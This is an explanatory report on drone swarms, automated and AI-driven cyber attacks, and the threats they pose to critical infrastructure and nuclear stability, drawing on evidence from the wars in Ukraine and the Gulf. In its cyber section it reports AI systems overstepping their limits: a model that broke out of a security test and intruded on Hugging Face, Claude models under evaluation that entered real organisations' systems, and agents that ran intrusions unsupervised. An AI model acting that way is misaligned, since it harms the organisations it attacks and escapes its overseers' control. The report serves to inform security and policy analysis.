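# Drone swarms and automated cyber attacks as threats to critical infrastructure and strategic stability

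## What drone swarms, automated cyber attacks and strategic stability are

A drone swarm is a group of drones that adjust to one another in flight, without a person steering each one. An automated cyber attack is a computer break-in or act of sabotage in which software carries out steps that human hackers once did by hand. Since about 2025, that software has increasingly included AI. Governments worry about swarms and automated attacks together because each costs little compared with the damage it can do. Both can strike critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, fuel and communications whose failure would seriously harm a society. They could also damage the bombers, radars and communication links that nuclear deterrence depends on. That damage would threaten strategic stability, a state in which nuclear rivals have no rational incentive to escalate to using nuclear weapons.

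News reports and official statements use "swarm" and "autonomous" loosely. They may call a hundred drones a swarm even if the drones don't coordinate, or call a cyber attack autonomous when a hacker only asked a chatbot for help. Uncoordinated drones are still dangerous, but neither case is good evidence of what coordinating drones or an AI acting alone can do.

### When many drones are a swarm

A mass drone attack consists of many drones launched together, whether or not they coordinate. In January 2018, thirteen crudely made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria on the same night, and some Western media called it the first swarm attack. Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* instead classed the drones as a loose formation, because drones in a swarm communicate in flight and respond together to changing conditions. A Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy was also called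 a swarm attack, but people were controlling those drones remotely, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

The hundreds of drones in an aerial light show look like a swarm, but each follows a path that a designer wrote beforehand, and if one falls, the others do not move to fill the gap. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, lists pre-programmed flight among the methods of swarm control, along with central control, in which a ground station or a lead drone directs the rest, and distributed control, in which the drones share information and work out their movements between them. This report uses a narrower definition that excludes pre-programmed flight, because no drone's path depends on what the others do. It includes both central and distributed control, provided that the paths change in flight. Central control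 has the weakness that the group depends on one station or one aircraft.

Specialists disagree about the rest of the definition. GAO requires at least three drones, while an article in Defence and Security says two could qualify with the right software. The same article quotes the analyst Zak Kallenborn, who requires communication, collective decisions and some form of AI. *Defining the Swarm*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, favours a common minimum definition to which each group of users can add its own requirements. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* requires that the drones operate without continuous human steering and can identify targets, which includes drones that find their targets independently of one another.

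Much of this disagreement comes from confusing how much a drone can do without its pilot with how far it coordinates with other drones. A drone can recognise a bomber by itself without coordinating with any others. On the stricter view, the Bulletin article concluded that swarms did not yet exist on the battlefield. They now exist on a small scale. Once a person has chosen the target, software used by Ukrainian units coordinates a few drones to determine which will strike first and when.

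A mass drone attack relies on numbers, and the usual measure of its success is leakage, the share of attacking drones or missiles that get past the defence. Suppose a base has 50 interceptors, fires each at a different drone, and hits four times in five. Against 50 drones it stops 40, so leakage is 20 per cent. Against 100 drones it still stops only 40, so leakage rises to 60 per cent, even without coordination among the attackers. Coordination gives the attacker a further advantage because, as GAO points out, a swarm can continue its task after losing individual drones. The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spends to make it. A defender who spends $3 million to stop a $1 million attack faces a ratio of three, and may run out of money or interceptors even while winning every engagement.

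### From fixed rules to unattended AI

The absence of a human operator is a poor test of autonomy in cyber attacks, too. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, needs no operator once released. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, followed rules its makers had written in advance. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a framework for security practitioners, reserves "automation" for software that executes predefined tasks and "autonomy" for systems that adapt to situations they weren't programmed for. In a September 2026 passage quoted by Gizmodo, Google's threat analysts similarly contrasted traditional scripts with systems that reason through complex tasks and make decisions as they go.

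These newer systems rely on AI agents, which are AI models that plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools. How much the AI does varies widely. In an AI-assisted intrusion, people choose each step and use AI to help with tasks such as drafting a deceptive email or summarising stolen files. In an AI-orchestrated intrusion, AI agents carry out most steps, and people set goals and approve key decisions.

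Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the model case of orchestration. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic contrasted this with a case from June 2025, in which people had directed the operation throughout.

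Some AI systems have gone beyond orchestration and carried out intrusions with no human direction. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stated that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system conducting a real attack from end to end. In July, the AI platform Hugging Face suffered one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an AI agent system that drove the intrusion "end to end". Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) identified the intruder as an OpenAI model that had broken out of a cybersecurity test, with nobody directing the attack. In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from basic prompting to frameworks of several autonomous agents. One framework, which Google named exploit_agent, found flaws in widely used software and broke in through them. Otto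 (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts believe no human was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion.

Each of these cases has been called a "first", and the claims are compatible because people played a different role in each. Anthropic's case was largely automated but had human approvals. The Hugging Face case had no approvals and no attacker in the ordinary sense, since the model strayed out of a test. In Google's case, people wanted an attack and left the machine to carry it out. A person still had to build and start the system, and its configuration file included instructions on where the user should enter access keys.

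Formal scales are of limited help. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars. At Level 0 there are no tools, at Level 2 an AI helps to plan while people execute, and at Level 5 AI handles every security task in all conditions. In the *CAI Fluency* version, a Level 3 system can complete whole attack sequences in specific, well-defined scenarios. Google's exploit_agent seems closer to Level 3 than to Level 5 in capability, yet nobody supervised it. The scale mostly ranks breadth of competence, and a narrow system can run unsupervised if its owner accepts the failures.

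A legal or policy definition may draw the boundaries differently. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) counts a system as an autonomous cyber weapon only if it acts under a state's authorisation and selects its own targets and actions without real-time human approval of each engagement. This definition excludes Anthropic's case because people chose the targets, and the Hugging Face case because no state authorised it.

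### How a computer moves water

Published accounts of these intrusions describe stolen data, stolen credentials and compromised websites. To flood a street or black out a town, an attacker must affect operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run physical equipment, as distinct from office IT.

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves or breakers, which cut the current in a power line. In a town's water system, for example, a sensor measures the level in a tank and sends the reading to a PLC, which engineers have set to start the pump when the tank is below 40 per cent full and stop it at 90 per cent. As the pump runs, the level rises, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats. In a power network, a PLC might use the same kind of loop to open or close a breaker. NIST, the US standards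 institute, describes such loops in its 2023 guide to OT security, with cycles that take anything from milliseconds to minutes.

An operator in a control centre, which may be many miles away, can see the water level on a screen and change the settings. In one of NIST's examples, the control centre collects readings at intervals such as five or sixty seconds. Equipment at the site handles the fast control, so the tank can usually keep filling and emptying if the link to the centre fails for a while.

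There is also an independent safety system, which on a water tank may be only a float switch that cuts power to the pump when water nears the rim, regardless of the PLC's commands. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities have more elaborate systems with their own sensors, logic and valves. Designers traditionally kept this equipment physically and logically separate from the ordinary controls, although NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate.

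Now suppose that an intruder gets into the water company's email and billing systems. The intruder can read letters, steal customer records and lock files, but the pump runs as before. To reach the pump, the intruder would have to cross into another network, which often uses different protocols and which control engineers usually manage instead of IT staff. The intruder would also need some understanding of the pumping process. A false reading on the operator's screen does not by itself move any water. Even if the intruder sends a command that does, the float switch may stop the pump, or the operator may notice and drive up the hill.

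These barriers have weakened. According to NIST, OT was once isolated and ran on specialised equipment, but it increasingly runs on ordinary computers connected to corporate networks. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while OT often stays in service for 10 to 15 or longer, sometimes on operating systems that vendors no longer support. Updates may have to wait for a shutdown scheduled days or weeks ahead. An office breach can also stop a plant indirectly, if the owner halts production as a precaution. This differs from an intruder taking control of the plant, and counts of "attacks on utilities" that combine the two overstate how often intruders have reached the control systems.

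A physical failure in one system can spread to others. NIST gives the example of a disrupted communications network that leaves a power company unable to monitor and control its grid. A large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance causes a wide blackout that affects refineries, pipelines and water treatment.

### Deterrence and escalation

States try to prevent such attacks mainly through deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation, and deterrence by denial, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed. Suppose an attack is worth B to the attacker and succeeds with probability p, while retaliation follows with probability q and does the attacker harm C. The attack looks worthwhile only if p × B is greater than q × C. Denial lowers p, for example through air defences and well-separated control networks. Punishment raises q or C through a credible threat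 of retaliation. Keeping q high is especially hard with cyber attacks, because a state must know whom to retaliate against. In the exploit_agent case, Google named no group or state, and its attribution to Russian speakers rested on comments in the code.

Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the threat of punishment, and therefore on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. States protect that ability by hiding submarines at sea or moving missiles around on land. But surviving weapons are of little use if no order reaches them, so second-strike capability depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as much as on the missiles. NC3 consists of the sensors, communication links and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack and direct nuclear forces.

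Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that applies during a confrontation, and it holds when neither side expects to do better by striking first. A government that fears losing its missiles or its NC3 in the next hour has a reason to use them now, even if it never wanted a war, and its rival can work this out too. The *Introduction* to a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies disputes the word "rational" in the standard definition of strategic stability. It argues that stress, short deadlines and mental shortcuts make it untenable to assume that leaders will choose rationally in a crisis. If this is right, a balance of forces that looks stable on paper could still fail.

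Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems, so that an attack on one can damage or threaten the other. It makes attacks easier to misread. Suppose a satellite carries messages for both tank brigades and nuclear missile crews. If a state disables it to show that it is ready to fight at a higher level, the escalation is deliberate. If the state wanted only to silence the tank brigades, but the other side concludes that a nuclear strike is coming, the escalation is inadvertent, because the state chose the attack but did not expect it to be seen as escalatory. Escalation is accidental when no responsible leader chose the triggering event, as when malware spreads to the satellite by mistake or a warning system malfunctions.

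Some Cold War near misses were accidental. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alerts that spread to other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm for the start of a war sounded by mistake. The *Introduction*, citing Scott Sagan's book *Limits of Safety*, recounts that an officer recognised the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

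### What each kind of evidence can show

Wars provide the most direct evidence, because the weapons are real and the defenders are trying to stop them, but many of the numbers come from the belligerents. After Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's 2025 drone strike on Russian bomber bases, Ukraine's security service claimed 41 aircraft hit, while Scientific American reported conservative counts of a dozen or more bombers destroyed. An aircraft can be hit without being destroyed, so the two figures are not directly comparable, and we can't tell from either how the same drones would fare against another country's defences.

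The evidence a reported intrusion provides depends on who observed it. Anthropic could see only the use of its own model, and inferred the AI's independence partly from request rates too fast for a person. A victim sees its own network and may know little about the attacker's side. According to the roundtable, the cyber cases that become public probably differ from daily routine, because they come to light sporadically, presumably when their effects are notable. The companies that publish the reports often also sell AI or security services, which is a good reason to want a second source but not to dismiss their findings.

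Tests let researchers set the conditions, repeat the trial and count failures. For cyber attacks they often use a cyber range, an isolated copy of a network built for testing attacks and defences. Success on a range shows that an AI agent can complete a given sequence of steps, but not that it would succeed against a real utility with alert staff and some thirty-year-old equipment. Results also date quickly, and the isolation sometimes fails. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) found that Claude models under test had entered the real systems of three organisations. In a later assessment, Anthropic explained that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Drone tests have a similar limit, because conditions on a trial field differ from those on a battlefield.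 In 2023, GAO listed tracking many drones in uncontrolled surroundings among the significant unsolved problems.

Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions. The calculation about 50 interceptors is a simple example. Its arithmetic is certain, but the result depends on the guess that four shots in five hit. Models are most useful for finding thresholds, such as the number of drones at which a defence runs out of interceptors, and least useful for predicting what will happen on a particular night.

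War games put people in the role of leaders and record their choices. They can reveal reasoning that equations leave out, including misunderstandings between the teams. But the players risk nothing, and whoever writes the scenario decides which options look natural. The roundtable also warns about using games and simulations to make up for missing data on nuclear crises when training AI systems, since errors in the invented data could carry over into the systems' advice during a real crisis.

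Research on nuclear escalation has to rely on theory more than research on any other part of this subject, because no war between nuclear-armed rivals has ever ended in a nuclear exchange. Theory can identify how escalation could happen and under what conditions, but not how often. The contributors to the roundtable are collectively pessimistic about the short to medium term, but they acknowledge that the use of cyber weapons, hypersonic missiles and other new technology in Ukraine has so far not contributed to nuclear escalation. The absence of escalation in one war is consistent with either a very small risk or a substantial one that happened not to materialise.

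## What recent wars show about mass drone attacks on infrastructure

Most of the wartime evidence on mass drone attacks against civilian infrastructure comes from three campaigns: Russia's against the Ukrainian power system, Iran's against Gulf energy sites in 2026, and Ukraine's against Russian refineries. In all three, drones repeatedly got past air defences and forced expensive repairs. Russia and Iran also fired missiles, often at the same sites, so drones caused only part of the damage in those two campaigns.

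### Abqaiq in 2019

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the Abqaiq oil-processing plant in Saudi Arabia and the Khurais oilfield. Saudi officials counted 18 drones and seven cruise missiles. The attack cut Saudi output by 5.7 million barrels a day, about half the kingdom's production and roughly 5 per cent of world supply. Oil prices rose by nearly 15 per cent on the next trading day. Yet Aramco, the state oil company, kept customers supplied from storage and restored production within weeks.

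Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility for the attack on the Abqaiq oil plant. The US and Saudi governments blamed Iran, which denied it, and UN investigators later concluded that the Houthis were unlikely to be responsible. The attack showed that about two dozen weapons could briefly move world oil prices. But it lasted only one morning, and Aramco could repair the plant without coming under fire again.

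### Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian power system

Russia began nationwide attacks on Ukraine's power plants in October 2022 and has continued them since. The International Energy Agency's report *Energy System Resilience* cites Ukrainian energy ministry figures of 4,500 attacks on energy infrastructure in 2025, involving 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones. Households went without power for 1,951 hours, more than a fifth of the year.

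The shortage of generating capacity built up over years and had several causes. An earlier IEA assessment put Ukraine's dispatchable capacity, the capacity of plants that can adjust their output on demand, at about 38 gigawatts (GW) before 2022. Ukraine lost 19 GW in the first year of the war, some of it because Russia occupied the plants, and another 9 GW in 2024. By mid-January 2026, demand had reached 18 GW in severe cold, but the system could supply only about 11 GW. Some areas, including Kyiv, lost power for 17 hours or more a day.

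*Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026) uses daily surveys to track power outages in Ukraine. Outages averaged almost 12 hours across the country's regions on 8 February and fell below two hours by early March. Despite three waves of attacks in that period, Ukraine avoided a system-wide blackout.

Russia's main long-range drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia builds under the name Geran. It flies to a target and explodes there. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine gained the advantage in spring 2026 with interceptor drones, small aircraft that destroy other drones in the air, and that Russian launches declined. Russia then turned to jet-powered Shaheds, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July.

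Ukraine's small mobile units were stopping 95 to 99 per cent of conventional Shahed drones but no more than 40 to 60 per cent of the newer jet versions, as Popova reported in *The winter war* (2026). The jets were harder to stop because of their speed. They fly at 400 to 500 kilometres an hour, compared with up to 250 for a conventional Shahed, and were too fast for most of the interceptors Ukraine had built by then.

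National interception figures for the autumn come from four sources. Myronyshena's *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (2026) reports President Zelensky's figures for September. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) covers October. Owl Insight's newsletter *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026) totals the Ukrainian Air Force's daily reports for November. Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026) reports the General Staff's interception rates for a week in late November.

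| Period in 2026 | Source | Drones launched | Share stopped: all | Jet-powered | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Zelensky, in Myronyshena | over 2,730 (jets only) | – | about 55% | – |
| October | Armed Forces of Ukraine | 6,473 | 75% | 66% | 89% |
| November | Owl Insight | 6,421 | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| One week, late November | General Staff, in Vivdych | about 1,900 | about 83% | 77% | 91% |

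Some of these percentages, and the weekly launch total, were calculated by dividing the published counts. From October on, jet-powered drones got through two and a half to three times as often as other drones. In Owl Insight's November count, they made up 44 per cent of launches but 66 per cent of the 1,137 drones that Ukraine did not down. Ukraine downed a larger share of them each month, however, which suggests that its defences were catching up. Drones that get past the defences may still crash or miss, so the number that get through is an upper limit on hits.

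The counts do not match well enough for finer comparisons. For October, the Armed Forces reported 4,859 Shahed-type drones destroyed, while the figures in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) add up to 7,143 long-range attack drones and decoys. Most of the gap probably comes from the decoys and a lighter drone called the Gerbera, which the ministry's total also includes. Owl Insight's November series, which it describes as covering night-time attacks, contains 2,809 jets for the whole month. Vivdych's figures imply about 1,100 in a single week, so many may have flown by day. Prime Minister Serhii Koretskyi had forecast up to 6,500 for November. The true number was probably lower, but these sources don't show by how much.

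NV's *Why autumn Russian strikes are already cutting power, subway runs, and water* (2026) quotes analysts who say that by autumn Russia was concentrating less on large power stations and more on the substations that carry electricity into cities. Russia still attacked power stations, however. EconoTimes' *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer* (2026) relays an interview in which Maxim Timchenko, who runs Ukraine's largest power company, DTEK, said one station had faced dozens of drones, 25 cruise missiles and six or seven ballistic missiles in a single barrage. The damage at that station therefore cannot be attributed to drones alone.

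On the morning of 5 December, attacks had left customers in six regions of Ukraine without power, and grid operators planned round-the-clock scheduled cuts across most of the country for the next day, according to h.ua's *6 грудня в більшості областей запровадять цілодобові відключення електроенергії* (2026), a digest of Ukrainian news reports.

### Iran's attacks in the Gulf

Drone damage is easier to tell from missile damage in the Gulf, because governments and companies there often said what had hit each site. Iran attacked its neighbours during about six weeks of war with the United States and Israel, which ended in a ceasefire on 7 April 2026, US time. The table below draws mainly on Insurance Journal's *Here's a List of Gulf Energy Infrastructure Damaged in Iran War* (2026), which Bloomberg compiled. The five-year figure for Ras Laffan comes from The Maritime Executive's *After Ceasefire,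 Iranian Attacks Cut Saudi Oil Production*, and the account of debris at Habshan comes from The New Arab's *Mapping the attacks on the Gulf since the US-Iran ceasefire* (2026).

| Reported cause | Site | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | Ras Laffan gas complex, Qatar | 2 of 14 production lines out for up to five years |
| Drones | East-West pipeline, Saudi Arabia | flow down by 700,000 barrels a day |
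| Drones | Ras Tanura refinery, Saudi Arabia | temporary halt, then restart |
| Drones | Mina Al-Ahmadi refinery, Kuwait | fire in several units |
| Drones | Shah gas field, UAE | fire, operations suspended |
| Drones | Shaybah oilfield, Saudi Arabia | repeated attacks, no reported damage |
| Falling debris | Ruwais refinery, UAE | several fires |
| Falling debris | Habshan gas plant, UAE | at least one death, fire and shutdown |

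Missiles did the longest-lasting damage. The two lines they damaged at Ras Laffan, which turn gas into liquid for shipping, accounted for 17 per cent of the complex's capacity. Drones more often caused fires and shutdowns, some of which ended quickly. This fits the fact that ballistic missiles usually carry far larger warheads, although a list of named sites isn't a controlled comparison. Successful interceptions also caused damage, because wreckage from the downed weapons started the fires at Ruwais and Habshan.

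The pipeline strike shows that drones can disrupt a system by hitting one critical part. With the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed, Saudi Arabia was sending its crude through the East-West pipeline to the Red Sea. On 8 April a drone attack on a pumping station cut the flow by 700,000 barrels a day, roughly a tenth of the line's capacity. Attacks on the Manifa and Khurais oil facilities each reduced production capacity by 300,000 barrels a day. The Maritime Executive attributes those losses to drones too, while Bloomberg's list does not specify the weapon. MEES, an oil-industry weekly, judged the week's strikes by far the most damaging that Iran had made on Saudi Arabia in the conflict.

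Iran also hit infrastructure outside the oil and gas industry. Kuwaiti authorities reported that dozens of drones had severely damaged oil facilities, three power stations and desalination plants. They said that air defences had downed 28 drones on 8 April, and the UAE reported downing 35 drones and 17 ballistic missiles the same day. These figures don't give interception rates without the number launched. In early March, Amazon's cloud-computing business said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the UAE and that a strike nearby had damaged another in Bahrain, interrupting services for customers in the region.

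In late March 2026, the consultancy Rystad Energy first estimated the repair bill at $25 billion, according to *$25 Billion in Middle East War Damage To Disrupt Energy Supply Chains* (2026), an article in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers. Three weeks later, Rystad had raised its estimate to between $34 billion and $58 billion, according to JPT's *War Damage Reshapes Global Energy Supply Chains and Project Economics*. The revised estimate included $3 billion to $8 billion for power stations, desalination plants, smelters and steelworks.

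Rystad's $58 billion figure includes damage that Iran's drones did not cause. Up to $19 billion of it is for damage in Iran from American and Israeli strikes. At the high end, the other countries account for about $39 billion, which includes the damage from Iranian missiles at Ras Laffan and elsewhere. Rystad's published figures do not list drone damage separately.

### Ukraine's attacks on Russian refineries

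Ukraine's campaign better shows what drones can do with little help from missiles. Its drones have hit Russian refineries regularly since early 2024. Reuters calculated that they had shut about 14 per cent of Russia's refining capacity by late March that year, and at least 17 per cent, or 1.1 million barrels a day, in August 2025. Russia restricted petrol exports, and drivers in some regions queued for fuel.

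Actual production fell much less. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Russian refineries had processed only about 3 per cent less oil that year than the year before. They normally run below full capacity, so when a drone disabled one unit, the company could often start up an idle one. Counting disabled capacity therefore overstates the loss of fuel, at least until the spare units run out.

The attacks have grown since. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) adds up the Russian defence ministry's daily claims. The ministry reported shooting down an average of 118 Ukrainian drones a day at the start of 2026 and more than 500 a day in November. Its claims for the year passed 122,000, and the largest for a single night was 1,441, on 16–17 November. According to Owl Insight, most of the targets in November were industrial and economic, including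 refineries and chemical plants.

These numbers don't show how many drones get through, because the ministry reports only the drones it claims to have stopped and Ukraine does not usually publish how many it launches. Owl Insight considers the Russian data heavily manipulated and points to images of burning targets that residents post online. A rise in claimed interceptions could mean better defence, more attacks or looser counting.

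Russian officials' preparations offer some indirect evidence of damage. Stanovych (2026), in *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures*, reported that the energy minister described the grid as stable but listed mobile generators and equipment stockpiles. In a draft decree, the same ministry acknowledged that damage from sabotage and "unlawful interference" directly affects electricity and heat output.

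### What decides how long an outage lasts

How long a strike halts production depends on what it damages. According to Rystad, a plant can restart in as little as a week if only surface equipment needs replacing and contractors are already on site. Rebuilding a refinery's core units can take several years.

Having repair crews on site greatly speeds recovery. Aramco restarted Ras Tanura quickly after the attack because maintenance teams were already there for a planned shutdown. Crews on site were not enough at the Bapco refinery in Bahrain, where contractors were still finishing a $7 billion modernisation when attacks destroyed newly completed distillation units. The owner will probably have to bring in foreign contractors at wartime rates.

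Stubbe and colleagues found that crews in Ukraine often repaired damaged transmission equipment within hours or days. The work is dangerous, and more than 300 Ukrainian energy workers have died since 2022. Volodymyr Omelchenko, an energy analyst at the Razumkov Centre in Kyiv, told NV that Russia strikes a site, waits for the repair crew and then strikes again. Even without a second strike, drones circling nearby can keep the crew in a shelter for hours.

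Repair crews also need spares of the right type to replace damaged equipment such as large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines. High-voltage transformers have become one of the main bottlenecks in Ukraine because manufacturers everywhere have long backlogs. The IEA recommends standard designs, so that a spare from one site fits another, and stockpiles whose contents and locations the authorities track.

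Some parts are not stockpiled, so the owner has to wait for a manufacturer to make them. The lines at Ras Laffan need very large gas turbines, which only three companies make. At the start of 2026, before the war, those companies had backlogs of two to four years, partly because data centres wanted turbines for electricity. Most of the five-year estimate is therefore waiting time. Paying more does little to shorten the wait, except by displacing another buyer in the queue.

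Repeated attacks multiply the effect of these delays. Suppose that strikes disable 500 megawatts of generating capacity every week and each repair takes ten weeks. After a few months, about 5,000 megawatts will be out of service at any time. Halving either the repair time or the number of strikes would reduce the shortfall to 2,500 megawatts. Ukraine's power stations have been in roughly this situation. Stubbe and colleagues describe a cycle of destruction and repair that held conventional capacity between 10.5 and 12 gigawatts last winter, and Timchenko expected many of the stations hit in autumn 2026 to remain out of service until at least the following summer.

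Users don't always lose service when the grid fails. On 14 January 2026 the water company in the Ukrainian city of Mykolaiv used batteries and solar panels to keep pumps running through a blackout of about 12 hours. But production can also stay down after damage has been repaired. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected Gulf producers to need six to nine months after the war to bring wells and oilfield equipment back, allowing for unforeseen repairs, and warned that rushing could do lasting harm.

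### Whether the campaigns achieved their aims

Russia has changed its targets several times. In the first winter it mainly attacked the high-voltage grid, which Stubbe and colleagues interpret as an attempt to disable a system that Russia hoped to take over. From the second winter it also attacked turbines and boilers, which take longer to replace. In the winter of 2025–26 it concentrated on heating in large cities, seemingly to create a humanitarian crisis.

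At one point about half of Kyiv's apartment blocks had no heating, in temperatures as low as minus 20°C, but Ukraine did not surrender and its grid did not collapse. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs a Ukrainian energy research centre, told NV in November 2026 that he saw no technical basis for a total collapse, although he thought the system could not operate without foreign money. Ukraine's continuing dependence on that money for repairs may be the closest the campaign comes to a strategic result.

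Ukraine's campaign has a similar record. It has made the war more expensive for Russia, yet in September 2026 the Russian foreign minister again rejected a Ukrainian proposal to stop fighting along the current front line. In October President Trump announced a ceasefire on energy targets. Zelensky counted 76 Russian attacks on energy sites in the following week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*. Ukraine said it had held back at first, but it then resumed its own strikes. The ceasefire did not hold, even though both governments had a reason to want relief.

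The effect of Iran's drone attacks is harder to isolate. Iran obtained a ceasefire and negotiations, but only after weeks of American and Israeli bombing, and its most effective economic weapon was probably the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. By the ceasefire, Gulf producers had shut in some 11 million barrels a day of production, while the hits on two Saudi oil facilities that week had cut capacity by 600,000 barrels a day. The drones may have mattered most as a supplement to the closure, by threatening the pipeline and ports that bypassed the strait.

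On this evidence, mass drone attacks are much better at imposing costs than at forcing a government to give in. However, these wars may have been too short to settle the question, and Ukraine might have collapsed without allies to supply money and interceptors. A poorer or more isolated country might fare worse, but none of these campaigns targeted such a country.

### Unexplained drones and false sightings

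In all three wars the victim could usually name the attacker, because it was already fighting a known enemy or under attack from one, and could collect wreckage. But when drones and missiles continued to hit Gulf states after the April ceasefire, Iran denied launching them and, without giving evidence, accused Israel of staging the attacks. Nobody claimed the 28 March attack on the Omani port of Salalah, and Oman opened an investigation into who had carried it out and why.

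Attribution is much harder in peacetime, when an unidentified drone may leave nothing behind. In December 2018, reported sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport on and off for more than a day and disrupted about 1,000 flights. Police arrested two people, released them without charge and ended the investigation in 2019 without finding a culprit. The local police chief acknowledged that some sightings might have been of police drones.

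Europe had a larger wave of drone reports in autumn 2025. Copenhagen Airport closed for about four hours on 22 September after reports of drones. The Danish prime minister called it the most serious attack on Danish critical infrastructure so far and would not rule out Russian involvement, which Russia denied. Flights also stopped after drone reports in Munich in October and in Brussels and Liège in November, and the operator of the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium reported several drones above its site.

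The Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and the specialist website Dronewatch reviewed about 60 reported drone incidents in Europe from that autumn and found no public evidence of a drone in most of them. In more than a dozen, the supposed drone turned out to be something else, such as an ordinary aircraft or a star. People who have just read about drones look up more often, and the size and distance of a light in the night sky are hard to judge.

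This doesn't show that all the flights were imaginary, or that Russia had no part in the real ones. A drone that flew home would leave no wreckage. By contrast, when about 20 drones crossed into Polish airspace during a Russian attack on Ukraine in September 2025, Polish authorities recovered wreckage of Russian models and could name Russia as responsible within hours, though its intention remained in dispute.

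A false drone report may disrupt an airport as much as a real drone on the night, since a cautious controller has to stop traffic in either case. But a government considering retaliation needs to distinguish between them. If it treated every sighting as a Russian operation, it would sometimes retaliate when someone had only mistaken a star for a drone.

### How far the drones coordinated in flight

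Accounts of the three campaigns describe coordination that people planned before launch. Ukraine's defence ministry reported that in October 2026 Russia systematically changed flight routes and altitudes and combined attack drones with decoys and missiles. Planners can do all of this without the drones communicating with each other, as in a drone light show.

In 2025 Ukrainian engineers found radio modems in downed Russian Shaheds that relay signals from one drone to another, which can extend the range at which an operator receives video and corrects the course. A swarm would need a link like this, but a person still makes the decisions, and relaying a signal does not require the other drones to change what they are doing.

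None of the accounts of the Ukrainian, Gulf or Russian campaigns shows a large group of drones reassigning targets among themselves after losing some of the group. Such behaviour might be hard to recognise from the ground, so the lack of reports is only moderate evidence that it did not happen. Large numbers of drones, higher speeds, missiles and slow repairs are enough to explain the damage these sources describe.

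## Experiments with drones that coordinate among themselves

Researchers have flown 100 drones outdoors with no central controller. The drones steered around one another, and none collided. Reports of combat use in Ukraine describe groups of no more than eight. The 100-drone flight had good satellite positioning and faced no enemy, so it is better evidence of what coordination software can do than of how a swarm would perform in a war.

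### How a group flies without a pilot

In 1986 the programmer Craig Reynolds wrote a simulation of a bird flock that researchers still build on. Lawlor's lecture notes *Boids* summarise its three rules. Under separation, each bird steers away from neighbours that are too close. Under alignment, it adjusts its velocity towards its neighbours' average velocity. Under cohesion, it moves towards their average position. Each bird reacts only to those nearby, yet the flock moves as a single mass because a change of course spreads from neighbour to neighbour.

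Alignment is an example of what engineers call consensus. In *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007) set out a theory of how networked machines can agree despite delays and broken links. They define a consensus algorithm as a rule for exchanging information between neighbours. In the version that *Security Protection in Cooperative Control of Multi-agent Systems* (2021) describes, each machine broadcasts a number, then replaces it with a weighted mix of its own number and those it receives.

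Suppose three drones are flying east at 3, 6 and 12 metres a second. Drone B exchanges messages with both A and C, but A and C are too far apart to hear each other. At every step, each drone compares its speed with that of each neighbour and changes its own by a third of the difference:

new speed = own speed + ⅓ × (sum of neighbours' speeds minus own speed, taken one neighbour at a time)

| | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C |
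|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| After step 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| After step 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

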